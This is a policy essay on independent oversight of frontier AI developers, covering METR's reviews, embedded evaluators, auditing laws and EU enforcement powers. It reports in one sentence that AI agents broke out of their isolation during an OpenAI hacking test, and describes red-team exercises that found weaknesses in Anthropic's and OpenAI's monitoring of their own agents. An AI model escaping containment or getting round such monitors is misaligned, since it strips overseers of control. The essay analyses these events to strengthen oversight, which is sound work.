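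Outside reviews can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. But where redactions are heavy, the public has to trust METR's interpretation instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is less biased than Anthropic, which seems likely given who pays METR.

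METR had access to confidential evidence but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. An outside reviewer can correct for a developer's motive to favor one reading, but may still be unable to tell which reading is right.

### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who works inside a company can see what evidence it collects and what it ignores, and can object before a decision. That would have mattered at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when on-call staff let a hacking test continue after agents had broken out of their isolation. A reviewer reading a report months later could have described the mistake but not prevented it.

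In September Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, the first step in Amodei's proposal for slowing down, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Little is publicly known about what has happened since. In November McCandlish said that METR's study of Anthropic was separate from the pledge and had begun well before it. He called the study a good illustration of why embedded evaluators would be useful.

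The closest examples are short projects with a set task. In March METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its staff tried to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher worked inside the company with access to internal systems and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. A METR employee ran it with one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, and they also found new weaknesses.

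These projects show that developers will let outsiders look for faults in their safeguards. But the outsiders had agreed in advance what to examine and left after three weeks. A permanent evaluator would need to be free to look at things the company had not thought to show anyone. METR didn't have this freedom when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, since the records OpenAI shared left out the warnings in May.

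Developers have a reason to limit access, because every outsider who holds confidential data is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

A permanent evaluator might also come to think like the company, as Boeing's authorized representatives may have done. Those representatives worked for Boeing. Embedded evaluators would have a different employer, but they would still spend their days with the company's staff and need their cooperation. Neither pledge is worth much without terms that would help prevent this, such as requiring the evaluators' employer to move them regularly, barring the developer from having them removed, and letting them report to the board or a regulator without permission.

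### What the law lets outsiders do

None of these remedies determines whose estimate decides the release when the reviewer and the company disagree. In the earlier example, one evaluator put the chance of danger at 14% and another at 7%, and the company would stop the release at 10%. If the reviewer estimates 14% and the company 7%, the company releases the model unless someone can overrule it.

American law mostly doesn't provide for outside review that could correct a developer's reading of safety evidence. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to follow safety frameworks but lets them write their own. Gallagher reports that Anthropic responded by publishing a separate, less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed policy, which contains the rules on outside review, remains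 voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, but would learn little about whether its models were safe.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, so at least developers won't be the only ones checking their compliance. But if auditors measure a developer against its own framework, they will have the same problem. California has also passed laws concerning AI auditors. Such laws can make auditors more competent or independent, but that alone doesn't give them the power to reject a developer's judgement. The voluntary White House accord of September calls for an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

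The European Union goes furthest in letting an outsider replace the developer's reading with its own. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, and does not appear to have used them to withdraw a leading model. It would also usually act after a release, and would need its own experts to keep up with developers that replace their best models every few months.

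Gallagher points to financial auditing as an alternative, because companies there don't write the rules that auditors apply. An independent board, overseen by a federal regulator, sets American accounting standards. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which a government decides what outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of checking them. The policy analyst Dean Ball doubts that lawmakers should set detailed standards while the technology is changing so quickly, and thinks engineers should take the lead. The two positions are compatible if the engineers who write the standards don't work for the companies that have to meet them.

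A regulator with the final say may read ambiguous evidence too cautiously, just as a developer may read it too hopefully, because regulators get blamed for disasters but rarely for delaying a useful product by a year. That is a better reason to make regulators publish their reasoning and let developers appeal than to leave the decision with the company, at least for dangers that would fall mostly on people who have no stake in it. Developers are also trying to influence how much say regulators get. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, which leaked. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose criticisms thezvi lists, argues that the bill would override significant parts of state law and seems to make it extremely hard for the government to block a model.
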